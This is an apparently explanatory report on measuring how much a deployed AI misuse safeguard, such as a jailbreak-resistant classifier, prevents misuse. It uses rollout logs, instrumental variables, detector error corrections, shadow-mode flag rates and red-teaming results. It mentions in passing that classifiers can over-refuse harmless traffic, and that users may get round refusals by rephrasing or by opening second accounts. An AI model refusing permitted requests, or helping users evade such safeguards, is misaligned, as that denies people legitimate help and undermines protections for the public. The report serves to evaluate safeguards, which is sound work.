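# Estimating what a deployed AI safeguard does to misuse when the rollout itself also affects misuse

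## Why usage logs alone do not show what a safeguard does

A safeguard is a measure that blocks, limits or discourages harmful use of a deployed AI system. One common type is a classifier, a model that scans a conversation and stops the answer if it classifies the content as dangerous. A provider may switch a safeguard on for some accounts before others, to catch faults early or to spread the cost. During the rollout, the provider's usage logs cover accounts with and without the safeguard, but comparing the two groups does not by itself show how much misuse the safeguard prevents, because the rollout can also affect misuse.

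Comparing misuse between accounts with and without the safeguard is usually misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways that also affect misuse. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) traces economists' main response to this problem to the 1920s, when they began using instruments, which are factors that affect who receives a treatment but don't otherwise affect the outcome. The order of a rollout can serve as an instrument if the provider reaches accounts in random order. But a rollout often affects misuse in other ways too, for example when the provider emails a warning to every account it reaches. Econometric methods for instruments with such side effects can show how large the side effect would have to be to overturn a conclusion about the safeguard.

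### Safeguards, logs and who gets covered

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage screens every exchange with a linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which uses more compute and combines the probe with a separate classifier model. Only the second stage can trigger a refusal.

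Red-teamers, people who look for a system's weaknesses, spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. None found an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. In shadow mode, where the classifier flags exchanges without blocking them, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

These figures measure how hard the safeguard is to beat and how often it would interrupt a user, but not how many people misuse the model less because of it. Someone who meets a refusal may give up, rephrase the request or move to a competitor's product, and a flag rate counts false alarms together with real misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) calls existing evaluations "a patchwork of evidence" and proposes that developers use red-teaming to estimate how much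 effort evasion takes, then put that estimate into a quantitative model of how far such barriers dissuade misuse. This method predicts the deterrent effect, while usage logs offer a chance to measure it from what accounts did.

For each account and week, a provider can tell from its logs whether the safeguard was active (coverage, written D) and whether reviewers confirmed any misuse (Y). The logs don't show what the same account would have done that week with the opposite coverage. They often also omit why the account was or wasn't covered, which can strongly affect how much misuse to expect among covered accounts. Safety staff may apply a new classifier first to the accounts that worry them most, so the covered group contains many likely misusers. Cautious customers, such as schools, may also ask for the safeguard before anyone requires it, adding accounts that would not have misused the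 system anyway.

### A rollout to two million accounts

Take an invented provider with two million accounts. It splits them at random into two equal halves and switches the safeguard on for one half. The switch does not settle coverage completely. Some accounts in the other half already have the safeguard, and some accounts in the reached half run on old software that cannot support it. In the study week, coverage is 70% where the rollout has arrived and 10% elsewhere. The misuse rate, meaning accounts with at least one confirmed misuse event in the week per 10,000 accounts, is 34 in the reached half and 40 in the other. The logs divide into four cells:

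| Group | Accounts | Accounts with confirmed misuse | Misuse rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached, covered | 700,000 | 2,620 | 37.4 |
| Reached, uncovered | 300,000 | 780 | 26 |
| Not reached, covered | 100,000 | 1,300 | 130 |
| Not reached, uncovered | 900,000 | 2,700 | 30 |

An analyst who ignores the rollout and compares covered with uncovered accounts finds 3,920 misusing accounts among 800,000 covered ones, or 49 per 10,000, and 3,480 among 1.2 million uncovered ones, or 29 per 10,000. On this naive comparison, the safeguard appears to raise misuse by 20 per 10,000. Comparing accounts within each half does not solve the problem, because covered accounts have the higher rate in both, by about 11 per 10,000 in the reached half and by 100 per 10,000 in the other.

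Because the example is invented, it is possible to look behind the logs. Suppose the accounts are of three types. Always-takers have coverage whether or not the rollout reaches them, never-takers go without it either way, and compliers have it only if the rollout reaches them. The following rates would produce exactly the logs above:

| Type | Share of accounts | Misuse rate if covered | Misuse rate if uncovered |
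|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 130 | never observed |
| Compliers | 60% | 22 | 32 |
| Never-takers | 30% | never observed | 26 |

The safeguard lowers misuse among compliers by 10 per 10,000. The covered group consists of 600,000 compliers at a rate of 22 and 200,000 always-takers at 130, which averages 49. The uncovered group is half compliers at 32 and half never-takers at 26, which averages 29. The safeguard therefore appears to raise misuse by 20 per 10,000, because the always-takers, a quarter of the covered accounts, have a much higher rate than everyone else.

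The naive comparison can also overstate the safeguard's effect. If the always-takers were cautious customers with a misuse rate of 2, the covered group would average 17, and the naive comparison would show a reduction of 12, though the reduction among compliers would still be 10. An analyst who sees only the gap between covered and uncovered accounts cannot tell which situation produced it, or even whether it overstates or understates the effect.

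### Comparing the same accounts before and after

Comparing misuse by the same accounts before and after the safeguard arrives removes any difference between accounts that stays constant. But the comparison cannot separate the safeguard's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

In January 2025 Meta cut back the automated systems that found and removed threats, hate speech and harassment. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns on online harms, reported that abuse of US lawmakers on Facebook had tripled. According to WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), the researchers scraped nearly eight million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. The comments came from the six months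 before and the six months after the change, and the researchers used an AI system to pick out those likely to break Meta's current rules. The study had no comparison group of lawmakers whose pages kept the old moderation.

The total for abusive comments, as Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* gives it, went from 24,000 to 78,000. But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds that comments of every kind in the sample rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing the counts by those totals changes the picture:

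| | Six months before | Six months after | Growth in count | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 | 14 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 109 | 139 |

Bullying grew exactly as fast as commenting overall. Threats and hate speech became about two thirds more common per comment, so the growth in comments does not fully explain their increase. A lawmaker reading the page still saw three times as much abuse, and for some purposes that is the relevant number. But if the extra comments had a cause other than the change in moderation, the threefold increase greatly overstates how much abuse moderation had been preventing.

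Other changes at Meta probably affected hateful comments too. Ynetnews reports that Meta also stopped limiting political content in users' feeds and began to recommend it more actively, and the CCDH researchers blamed the combination of greater exposure and weaker moderation. Greater exposure could raise the number of hateful comments by bringing more people to the pages, and their share of all comments by bringing angrier people. The timing is also unclear. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, studied comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between January and early April 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that daily comments, both hateful and harmless, rose significantly from 4 February, some weeks after Meta's announcement.

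Political events also affect these numbers. *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (Christopher, Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports a fivefold rise in violent threats against candidates on X, a different platform, before the midterm elections. CCDH's earlier window includes the November 2024 presidential election, and its later window includes the first months of a new administration. It is hard to say which period would have had more abuse if Meta had changed nothing.

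Measurement can also change between periods. Scraping collects only comments that are still on the page, so the count rises when Meta deletes less, even if people write the same amount of abuse. The language models that labelled the comments were right about 79% of the time, according to Ynetnews. If they mistook some ordinary comments for abuse, the count of abuse would have grown with the volume of ordinary comments. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, but Meta's own figures have a similar weakness. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook and attributes it largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the company's samples.

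The CCDH researchers wrote that the rise in abuse and the fall in enforcement "track one another almost exactly". Automatic removals did fall, from 35 million to 17.2 million. But with only one period on each side of the change, any two quantities that moved in early 2025 will appear to track one another. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless treats the CCDH report as evidence of a causal link. The rollback may well have increased abuse, but the design cannot separate its effect from those of the recommendations, the news and the labelling.

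A provider that switches on a classifier in the same week as it releases a new model has the same problem. The random split in the running example avoids this problem because both halves are observed over the same week.

### Potential outcomes and the instrument

Statisticians express the difficulty with potential outcomes. Each account has two: Y(1), its misuse if covered, and Y(0), its misuse if uncovered. The effect of the safeguard on that account is Y(1) − Y(0). The logs contain Y(1) for covered accounts and Y(0) for uncovered ones, and never both for the same account in the same week. Writing E for an average, the naive comparison then splits into two parts:

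E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first term on the right is the safeguard's average effect on the accounts that have it. The bracket is the difference in misuse there would be between the two groups if nobody had the safeguard. Suppose that in the running example the safeguard also lowers the always-takers' misuse by 10, from 140 to 130. The effect on covered accounts is then −10 and the bracket is +30, which add up to the +20 in the naive comparison.

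The bracketed term comes from confounding, which means that some factor, here how risky an account is, influences both coverage and misuse. Imbens contrasts two traditions of dealing with confounding. Statisticians started from agricultural experiments that assigned fertilisers to plots at random, while economists started from settings in which people make choices. In one of Imbens's examples, people become hunters or fishermen according to which they do better, so comparing the two groups' catches does not show what an average person would gain by switching. Coverage is also chosen, by the provider's safety staff and by customers.

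An analyst can try to remove confounding by comparing accounts with the same age, region and history. This works only if coverage is unrelated to the potential outcomes among accounts that match on the recorded traits, a condition Imbens calls unconfoundedness. The condition fails if a safety team decides which accounts to cover using a tip from outside the company or a reviewer's hunch, and the analyst cannot detect this failure from the logs.

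An instrument leaves the choices alone and uses the part of coverage that chance decided. In the example, the instrument Z is 1 for the half of accounts that the rollout reaches and 0 for the others. Each account then has two potential values of coverage, D(1) if the rollout reaches it and D(0) if not. In the 1990s, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed what an instrument can identify when a treatment affects different people differently (reviewed in Girard and Guyonvarch, 2023, *Bridging Methodologies*). Their result requires four assumptions.

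- **Relevance.** The instrument changes the treatment: E[D(1) − D(0)] ≠ 0. Coverage of 70% in one half and 10% in the other shows that this rollout does.
- **Independence.** Z is unrelated to every account's potential coverage and potential misuse, as if a lottery had assigned it. The provider's random split makes this credible, since it should leave about the same mix of risky and cautious accounts in each half.
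- **Exclusion.** The instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment, so that if Y(z, d) is an account's misuse under instrument value z and coverage d, then Y(1, d) = Y(0, d). An account whose coverage stays the same must misuse the system equally whether or not the rollout reaches it, which a notice, a bundled update or a new detector could upset.
- **Monotonicity.** The instrument never pushes the treatment in opposite directions for different units: D(1) ≥ D(0) for every account. No account may lose coverage because the rollout reached it, as could happen if some customers who had chosen the safeguard for themselves switched it off once it became the default.

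Accounts that break monotonicity are called defiers, and the hidden rates above do not allow for any. A further condition, which Imbens notes both traditions usually take for granted, is that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. A misuser who is refused on one account and opens a second in the unreached half would violate this condition.

If all the assumptions hold, the analyst can divide the difference in misuse between the halves, −6, by the difference in coverage, 0.60, to get −10, which is the effect on compliers in the table of hidden rates. Random assignment ensures independence but not exclusion, and the logs alone cannot show whether exclusion holds. Another set of hidden rates, in which the safeguard lowers compliers' misuse by only 5 and the rollout lowers every reached account's misuse by a further 3, fits all four cells of the logs equally well.

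### Established methods, a new use

Researchers already use rollouts to study AI products. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba that randomly gave some customer-service agents access to an AI assistant. Many agents with access did not always use it, so the researchers treated access as an instrumental variable for use. The assumptions they list include exclusion, which means that access affects outcomes only through use.

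The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before giving it to users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) estimated the effect of access to the tool and did not try to isolate the effect of using it, which avoids the exclusion problem. A provider could likewise report that its rollout as a whole lowered misuse by 6 per 10,000. That figure is enough to decide whether to repeat the same rollout elsewhere, but it is little help if the provider wants to keep the classifier and drop the warning emails, or to compare this classifier with another.

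*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) comes closest to the problem of a direct effect. It follows software developers at a company where many more of them adopted AI tools after a mandate. A mandate could also raise output directly, by putting people under pressure. The researchers treat it as a "catalyst" for adoption and state that they do not estimate a separate direct effect.

None of these studies concerns a safeguard. Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that applies methods that relax the exclusion restriction to an AI safeguard, and the most recent search found no instrumental-variable study of one. The searches were brief, and providers may hold unreleased analyses. Still, the methods are well established in econometrics, and applying them to safeguards appears to be new. An analyst therefore has no published estimates of how strongly a safeguard's rollout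 affects misuse directly, and has to find a credible range from the provider's own rollout.

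## Deciding what to measure: misuse, coverage and the unit of analysis

An analyst has to define misuse and coverage before estimating anything, and preferably before seeing any results. From the same logs, an analyst can find a fall in misuse, no change or an increase, depending on whether they count attempts or successes, whether they count conversations or accounts, and which detector they use. The running example uses confirmed misuse per account in one week as the outcome and coverage as the treatment, but other definitions suit different questions.

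### Attempts, completed misuse and severity

A misuse attempt is a request for help that the provider prohibits, and the misuse is complete when the model gives that help. A classifier that blocks answers prevents completion directly, but it reduces attempts only if people react to it. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 accounts ask for prohibited help each week with or without the safeguard, and the safeguard cuts the number that get it from 40 to 34. Fewer accounts then complete misuse, even though just as many attempt it. The number of individual requests might even rise, because some people rephrase and try again after a refusal.

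Completed misuse is closer to harm than attempted misuse, so it is usually the better main outcome, and the running example counts it. Attempts are worth recording separately because, if they fall too, the safeguard or something else in the rollout is probably deterring people.

It is not always obvious whether misuse was completed. When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic re-routes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. The user still gets an answer, and a reviewer has to judge whether it helped. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, deals with a similar problem in grading attacks. Each answer was scored against a list of the key information an unrestricted model would give, and counted as harmful if it reached half the unrestricted model's score. A provider could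 apply a similar threshold to its logs, as long as reviewers use the same one for both halves of the rollout.

A single count also gives equal weight to every kind of misuse. Anthropic (2026) reports disrupting operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams and influence operations to biological misuse and weapons development. Suppose the 40 misusing accounts per 10,000 are 38 minor cases and 2 severe ones, and the 34 are 31 minor and 3 severe. The count has fallen by 15%, but if a severe case does 50 times the harm of a minor one, total harm has risen by 31%, from 138 units to 181. The weights are a matter of judgement, so an analyst should set them in advance or report each category separately. Separate reporting is more transparent, but severe cases are often too rare to give a usable estimate on their own.

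### How long to count for

A safeguard's effect can differ between its first week and three months later. People who misuse the system may need time to find a way round the safeguard, or may try several times before they give up. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft experiment with a one-time prompt that asked browser users to add a favourite site. Over four weeks, clicks on favourite sites rose by about 2%, but the whole increase came from the visit on which people saw the prompt. The effect of a notice that warns users about a new safeguard could plausibly fade in the same way.

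Some misuse also takes longer than a week. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A one-week window would capture only part of such an attempt, and an analyst might not recognise that part as misuse.

Lengthening the measurement window changes what the misuse rate measures. If the same 40 accounts in every 10,000 misuse the system each week, the four-week rate is still 40 per 10,000, but if different accounts do so each week, it is 160. A safeguard that makes persistent misusers act less often, without stopping them, could lower the weekly rate and leave the four-week rate unchanged. Reporting both the effect in each week after the safeguard is switched on and the total effect over a period chosen in advance would show this difference.

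### Counts, rates and the denominator

In a hypothetical rollout, two groups have 1,000 accounts each. The group without the safeguard has 10,000 conversations in a week, of which 40 are misuse. The group with it has 9,000 conversations, of which 36 are misuse. The count of misuse events is 10% lower with the safeguard, but the rate is 40 per 10,000 conversations in both groups.

Both figures are correct. The group with the safeguard produced less misuse, and a provider that cares about total harm should count that as a gain. But the unchanged rate suggests that the safeguard reduced misuse no more than other use. Perhaps it was slow or refused harmless requests, so people of every kind used the system a little less. The rate can also rise without any increase in misuse. If only legitimate users had cut back, there would be 40 misuse events in 9,000 conversations, or 44 per 10,000.

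Dmitriev and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary product tests. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN home page, clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times it appeared on users' screens rose by 200%. The share of displays that led to a click therefore fell by 40%, and by that measure alone the change would have looked like a failure. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting a ratio's numerator and denominator alongside it.

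An analyst can avoid most of the difficulty by dividing by the number of accounts assigned to each half, which the rollout cannot change. Dividing by active accounts would bring the problem back, because some accounts may stop using the system when the safeguard arrives. In an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing, sessions per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of link and among people who didn't, although the treatment had no overall effect. The treatment had moved some moderately active users from one group to the other, which raised the average in both. It is also useful to report conversations per assigned account, to show how much legitimate use the safeguard may be preventing.

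The unit of analysis also affects the size of the estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress, not misuse, but misuse rates depend on the unit in the same way. One worrying message among hundreds is enough to count a person in the first figure, but it barely raises the second. A rise in reports, a third possible unit, need not mean that more people are offending. OpenAI notes that it may file several child-safety reports about one user or one piece of content.

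Counting each account at most once keeps a few prolific misusers from dominating the result, but the count doesn't change when an account's misuse drops from twenty events a week to one. An account also may not correspond to one person, since a person may hold several accounts and a company's single account may serve thousands of users. But the provider in the running example assigned the rollout by account, so accounts are the natural unit for comparing its two halves.

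### Coverage or blocking as the treatment

Although blocking is what stops a dangerous answer, coverage is a better choice of treatment because it includes both blocking and deterrence, and the provider can control it. An account gets blocked mostly because its user tried to misuse the system, so a treatment based on blocking would depend on the behaviour under study. Coverage can also deter people whom the classifier never blocks, such as someone who hears about the safeguard and doesn't try. If blocking were the treatment, this deterrence would affect misuse by a route other than the treatment, and the exclusion restriction would fail even in a perfect rollout.

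Coverage can be partial. For example, Anthropic lets qualifying security professionals use its models with less blocking, in several tiers. An analyst could count those accounts as uncovered, covered or a separate level, but has to choose one rule and apply it to both halves. The same goes for accounts whose coverage changes midweek.

### What an imperfect detector does to the comparison

The calculations so far treat confirmed misuse as though it were all the misuse there is. In practice, reviewers can't read every conversation, so providers rely on detectors, automated systems that mark accounts or conversations as likely misuse. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true misuse that it marks. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it marks by mistake. Together they determine the rate that appears in the logs:

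observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true misuse rates in the two halves are 40 and 34 per 10,000 accounts, and the provider measures them using a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. In the last row of the table, the reached half also gets a better detector, with a sensitivity of 0.95. All figures in the table are per 10,000 accounts.

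| Group | True rate | Misuse correctly marked | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached | 40 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 42.0 |
| Reached, same detector | 34 | 27.2 | 10.0 | 37.2 |
| Reached, better detector | 34 | 32.3 | 10.0 | 42.3 |

With the same detector in both halves, the true difference of −6 appears as −4.8. The false alarms cancel almost exactly because the halves contain nearly the same number of innocent accounts. The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by 0.799, which is the detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same result for any two samples, provided the detector has the same error rates in both. Under that condition, the estimate has the right sign but is too close to zero.

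With the better detector in the reached half, the logged difference is +0.3, so the safeguard appears to have raised misuse slightly. Misuse actually fell by 6, but the new detector found 5.1 more misusing accounts per 10,000 than the old one would have. This is one kind of direct effect, because the rollout changed recorded misuse other than through coverage.

A change in the false-positive rate can distort the result just as much, even if the change looks much smaller. If the reached half's detector kept a sensitivity of 0.8 but its false-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.0015, the extra false alarms alone would move the observed difference from −4.8 to +0.2. Almost every account is innocent, so a tiny increase in the share wrongly flagged adds many accounts to the count.

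Error rates also depend on the unit of analysis. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent conversations, and each account has 50 conversations a week. If the errors are independent, the detector will wrongly flag about 4.9% of innocent accounts each week, or 490 per 10,000, which is far more than a true misuse rate of 40 per 10,000. A rollout that reduces legitimate use would also reduce false alarms per account, so misuse would seem to fall even if the detector stayed the same. Having a person confirm each flag removes most false alarms but doesn't find misuse that the detector missed.

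### Correcting for the errors

If the analyst knows the detector's error rates, the formula can run backwards. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the notation above it is:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

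This correction turns 42.0 back into 40. It also turns 42.3 back into 34 if the analyst uses the new detector's sensitivity for the reached half. But an analyst who applies the old sensitivity to both halves gets 40 and 40.4, and the correction enlarges the error because it divides the spurious difference of +0.3 by 0.799.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such a shared correction can make estimates worse. Fiedler used language models to grade two other models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Correcting both models' biology scores with one set of error rates produced a negative estimate with high apparent confidence, although the true difference was positive. In simulations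 where the grader's quality differed enough between the two models, the corrected estimate was worse than the uncorrected one. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model. For a rollout, this means measuring them separately in each half.

Measuring the detector's error rates takes a lot of review when misuse is rare. If 40 of every 10,000 accounts engage in misuse and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8, it misses 8 of the 40. To estimate the sensitivity directly, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 unmarked accounts to find those 8. *Beyond survivorship bias* recommends carrying the uncertainty in the error rates into the final interval, and warns that a weak classifier can leave the interval too wide to be informative. Keeping the detector constant takes much less work than correcting for a change in it.

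### Using the same, independent detector in both groups

These calculations suggest that any rollout study should measure misuse with a detector that is the same in both groups and independent of the safeguard.

To measure both groups the same way, the analyst has to match the model, the threshold, the share of flags that goes to reviewers, the reviewers' instructions and the logging. In one experiment on Skype's iPhone app, a new way of delivering notifications seemed to change how many calls connected. The new method kept the app running a few seconds longer, which gave it time to send more of its stored records to Microsoft, so fewer records went missing in the treated group. An analyst of a safeguard should likewise check that the rollout does not change which conversations the provider stores. It also helps if reviewers do not know which group a conversation comes from.

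The detector's independence from the safeguard matters because the safeguard's classifier blocks any dangerous answer it recognises, so any misuse that a covered account completes is misuse the classifier missed. Suppose the provider in the running example used this classifier as its only detector, and that it caught all misuse by uncovered accounts, whose users have no reason to disguise their requests. The logs would show no completed misuse by covered accounts. They would contain only the 780 uncovered misusing accounts in the reached half and the 2,700 misusing accounts in the other half, or 7.8 and 27 per 10,000. The difference would be −19.2 per 10,000, more than three times the true figure.

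Counting the classifier's blocks as misuse creates the opposite error. Only covered accounts can generate records of blocks, so misuse seems to rise wherever the safeguard is introduced.

YouTube's Violative View Rate avoids both errors. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it estimates the share of video views that go to videos breaking the rules, excluding spam. Staff sample views and send the videos to reviewers, so the estimate does not depend on what YouTube's removal systems caught. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that views matter more than how quickly a video comes down, since a video can reach thousands of people in the few hours before its removal.

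Even a measure like this changes when the rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to the published figures, attributes a slight increase in the Violative View Rate to stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025. Another entry records that, from the April–June 2025 report, a terminated channel counts only once even if it broke several rules. Changes like these distort a comparison between two halves in the same week much less than a comparison over time, provided they apply to both halves.

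An AI provider can do the same by storing conversations from both halves, running one fixed version of a separate detector over them afterwards, and sending the flagged ones to reviewers. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations would give some idea of what the detector misses.

### Shadow mode and what a flag rate means

A classifier in shadow mode scores live traffic without blocking anything, so the provider can learn how often it would intervene before users have any refusals to react to. Cunningham and colleagues ran their shadow test on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so 5 in every 10,000 queries would have been refused.

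An effect on misuse is the difference between misuse with and without the safeguard, so this flag rate can't measure it, because nobody has the safeguard in shadow mode. The flag rate also doesn't show how common misuse is. The true rate is about 0.6 per 10,000 queries if a tenth of the flags are real misuse and the classifier catches 80% of misuse, but 25 if all the flags are real and the classifier catches only 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an automated grader that caught roughly a fifth of the known types of fault in an AI agent's conversations. The grader found no faults in one set of data, but without human checks that result can't show how many there were.

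A flag rate also depends on where the provider sets the threshold. Anthropic says it gave the classifiers for Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than those for earlier models, which blocks more harmless requests so that it can be more confident of catching harmful ones. The early prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to red-teamers would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version that covered the same subjects refused about 1.7%, a difference too large to be explained by the amount of misuse on Claude.ai.

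Comparisons between flag rates need similar care. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate "on harmless queries", an 87% drop from the original system. But it defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries flagged, which could include some harmful ones. The 87% drop is from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations, using a version aimed only at chemical weapons. The paper also reports a 0.073% refusal rate for its own implementation of the older design, and 0.05% is about a third lower than that.

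Once the classifier starts blocking, its flag rate becomes even harder to interpret, because flags fall if misusers give up and leave but rise if they keep retrying. A safeguard that deterred every misuser would produce almost no flags except false alarms, and so would one that failed to recognise any misuse. In a rollout study, shadow mode is most useful for collecting baseline figures or running a separate detector on both halves.

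### Red-teaming and the safety case

Besides human red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests, in which the classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to under 5%. They built the attacks around ten questions about chemical weapons and removed any that failed against an unrestricted model. This is good evidence that the classifiers block attacks of this kind, but real misusers ask about other things and react to refusals. The safeguard in the running example could block 95% of a set of test attacks even though it cuts misuse among compliers by 31%, from 32 to 22 per 10,000.

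Clymer and colleagues try to bridge this gap with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which worked on their paper, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim is to find metrics and thresholds for deciding whether to deploy a model. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how much time each red-teamer spends per request answered. A separate test estimates how long it takes to regain access after an account ban, and the developer adds this time to the total.

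These times go into an "uplift model", which estimates the yearly harm from novices attempting one kind of large-scale attack:

R = a × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts, H is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards affect only p(t), by making each step take longer. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes ten harmful requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 20 days, or 200 requests. If getting 200 requests past the safeguards takes 30 days of extra work, the novice reaches the same 5% after 50 days. People who quit before then have a smaller chance of success, so the estimated harm falls. The developer calculates uplift as R with the protected model minus R in a world without the model.

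Several inputs come from expert surveys, and Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose conservative versions. The approach's large advantage over usage logs is that it can address harms too rare or too serious to wait for.

| Approach | What it observes | Question it answers |
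|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Hired or volunteer attackers, or prepared attacks | How hard is the safeguard to beat? |
| Shadow mode | Real traffic, with no intervention | How often would the safeguard intervene? |
| Safety case with an uplift model | Red-team effort and expert estimates | Is the expected harm from the protected model low enough to deploy it? |
| Rollout comparison | Real accounts, with and without the rollout | How much misuse does switching on the safeguard prevent? |

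Forecasts from simulations can miss by a wide margin. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares simulated rates of misbehaviour by the model GPT-5.4 with rates in real use. The simulation predicted that the model would claim to have had real-world experiences in 15.4 of every 100,000 replies. The researchers fixed this forecast after the model's release but before they looked at the measured rates. The measured rate was 34.5, so the previous model's rate of 49.0 would have been a closer forecast. This example concerns misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by its users, whose reactions to a safeguard are probably harder to simulate.

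Providers could also use usage logs to test the uplift model's assumption that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Under this assumption, which Clymer and colleagues make, a safeguard slows people down but never dissuades them from starting. A rollout comparison that records attempts as well as completed misuse would show whether the assumption holds for common kinds of misuse, such as fraud. For large-scale attacks, a provider would probably see too few attempts to tell.

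## The Wald ratio: dividing the change in misuse by the change in coverage

The Wald ratio is the division that turned the rollout's effect on misuse into the safeguard's effect on compliers: −6/0.60 = −10 per 10,000. *Inference for Instrumental Variables* (Kang, Peck and Keele, 2016) calls it the most frequently used estimator for problems of this kind.

### Deriving the ratio from the four assumptions

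The reduced form ρ is the misuse rate in the reached half minus the rate in the other half, 34 − 40 = −6. Because the provider split the accounts at random (independence), the two halves contain the same mix of accounts apart from chance. So ρ measures the average change in misuse that the rollout causes, across accounts of every type. Writing p for a type's share of all accounts, that average is:

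ρ = p(compliers) × change among compliers
 + p(always-takers) × change among always-takers
 + p(never-takers) × change among never-takers
 + p(defiers) × change among defiers

Monotonicity rules out defiers, so the last term is zero. Exclusion removes the always-takers and never-takers. Their coverage is the same in both halves, so a rollout that works only through coverage cannot change what they do. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025), a review of studies that use genetic variants as instruments, makes the same argument for genes. Compliers go from uncovered to covered when the rollout reaches them, so their change is the safeguard's effect, Y(1) − Y(0). This leaves:

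ρ = p(compliers) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]

The hidden rates of the running example show the cancellation:

| Type | Share | Misuse rate if reached | Misuse rate if not reached | Contribution to ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Compliers | 60% | 22 | 32 | −6 |
| Never-takers | 30% | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| All accounts | 100% | 34 | 40 | −6 |

The share of compliers comes from the coverage figures. In the reached half, both always-takers and compliers have coverage, which makes 70%. In the other half only the always-takers have it, which makes 10%. The first stage π is the difference, 0.60, and equals the share of compliers. Relevance guarantees that it is not zero, so the analyst can divide by it:

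β = ρ/π = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier] = −6/0.60 = −10 per 10,000

The result is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the safeguard's average effect among compliers.

Kang and colleagues point out that with random assignment and relevance, but without exclusion and monotonicity, the ratio is only the rollout's average effect on misuse divided by its average effect on coverage. For example, if a warning email changed the never-takers' misuse, their row in the table would no longer be zero, and anyone who read the ratio as the safeguard's effect would wrongly attribute that change to the safeguard.

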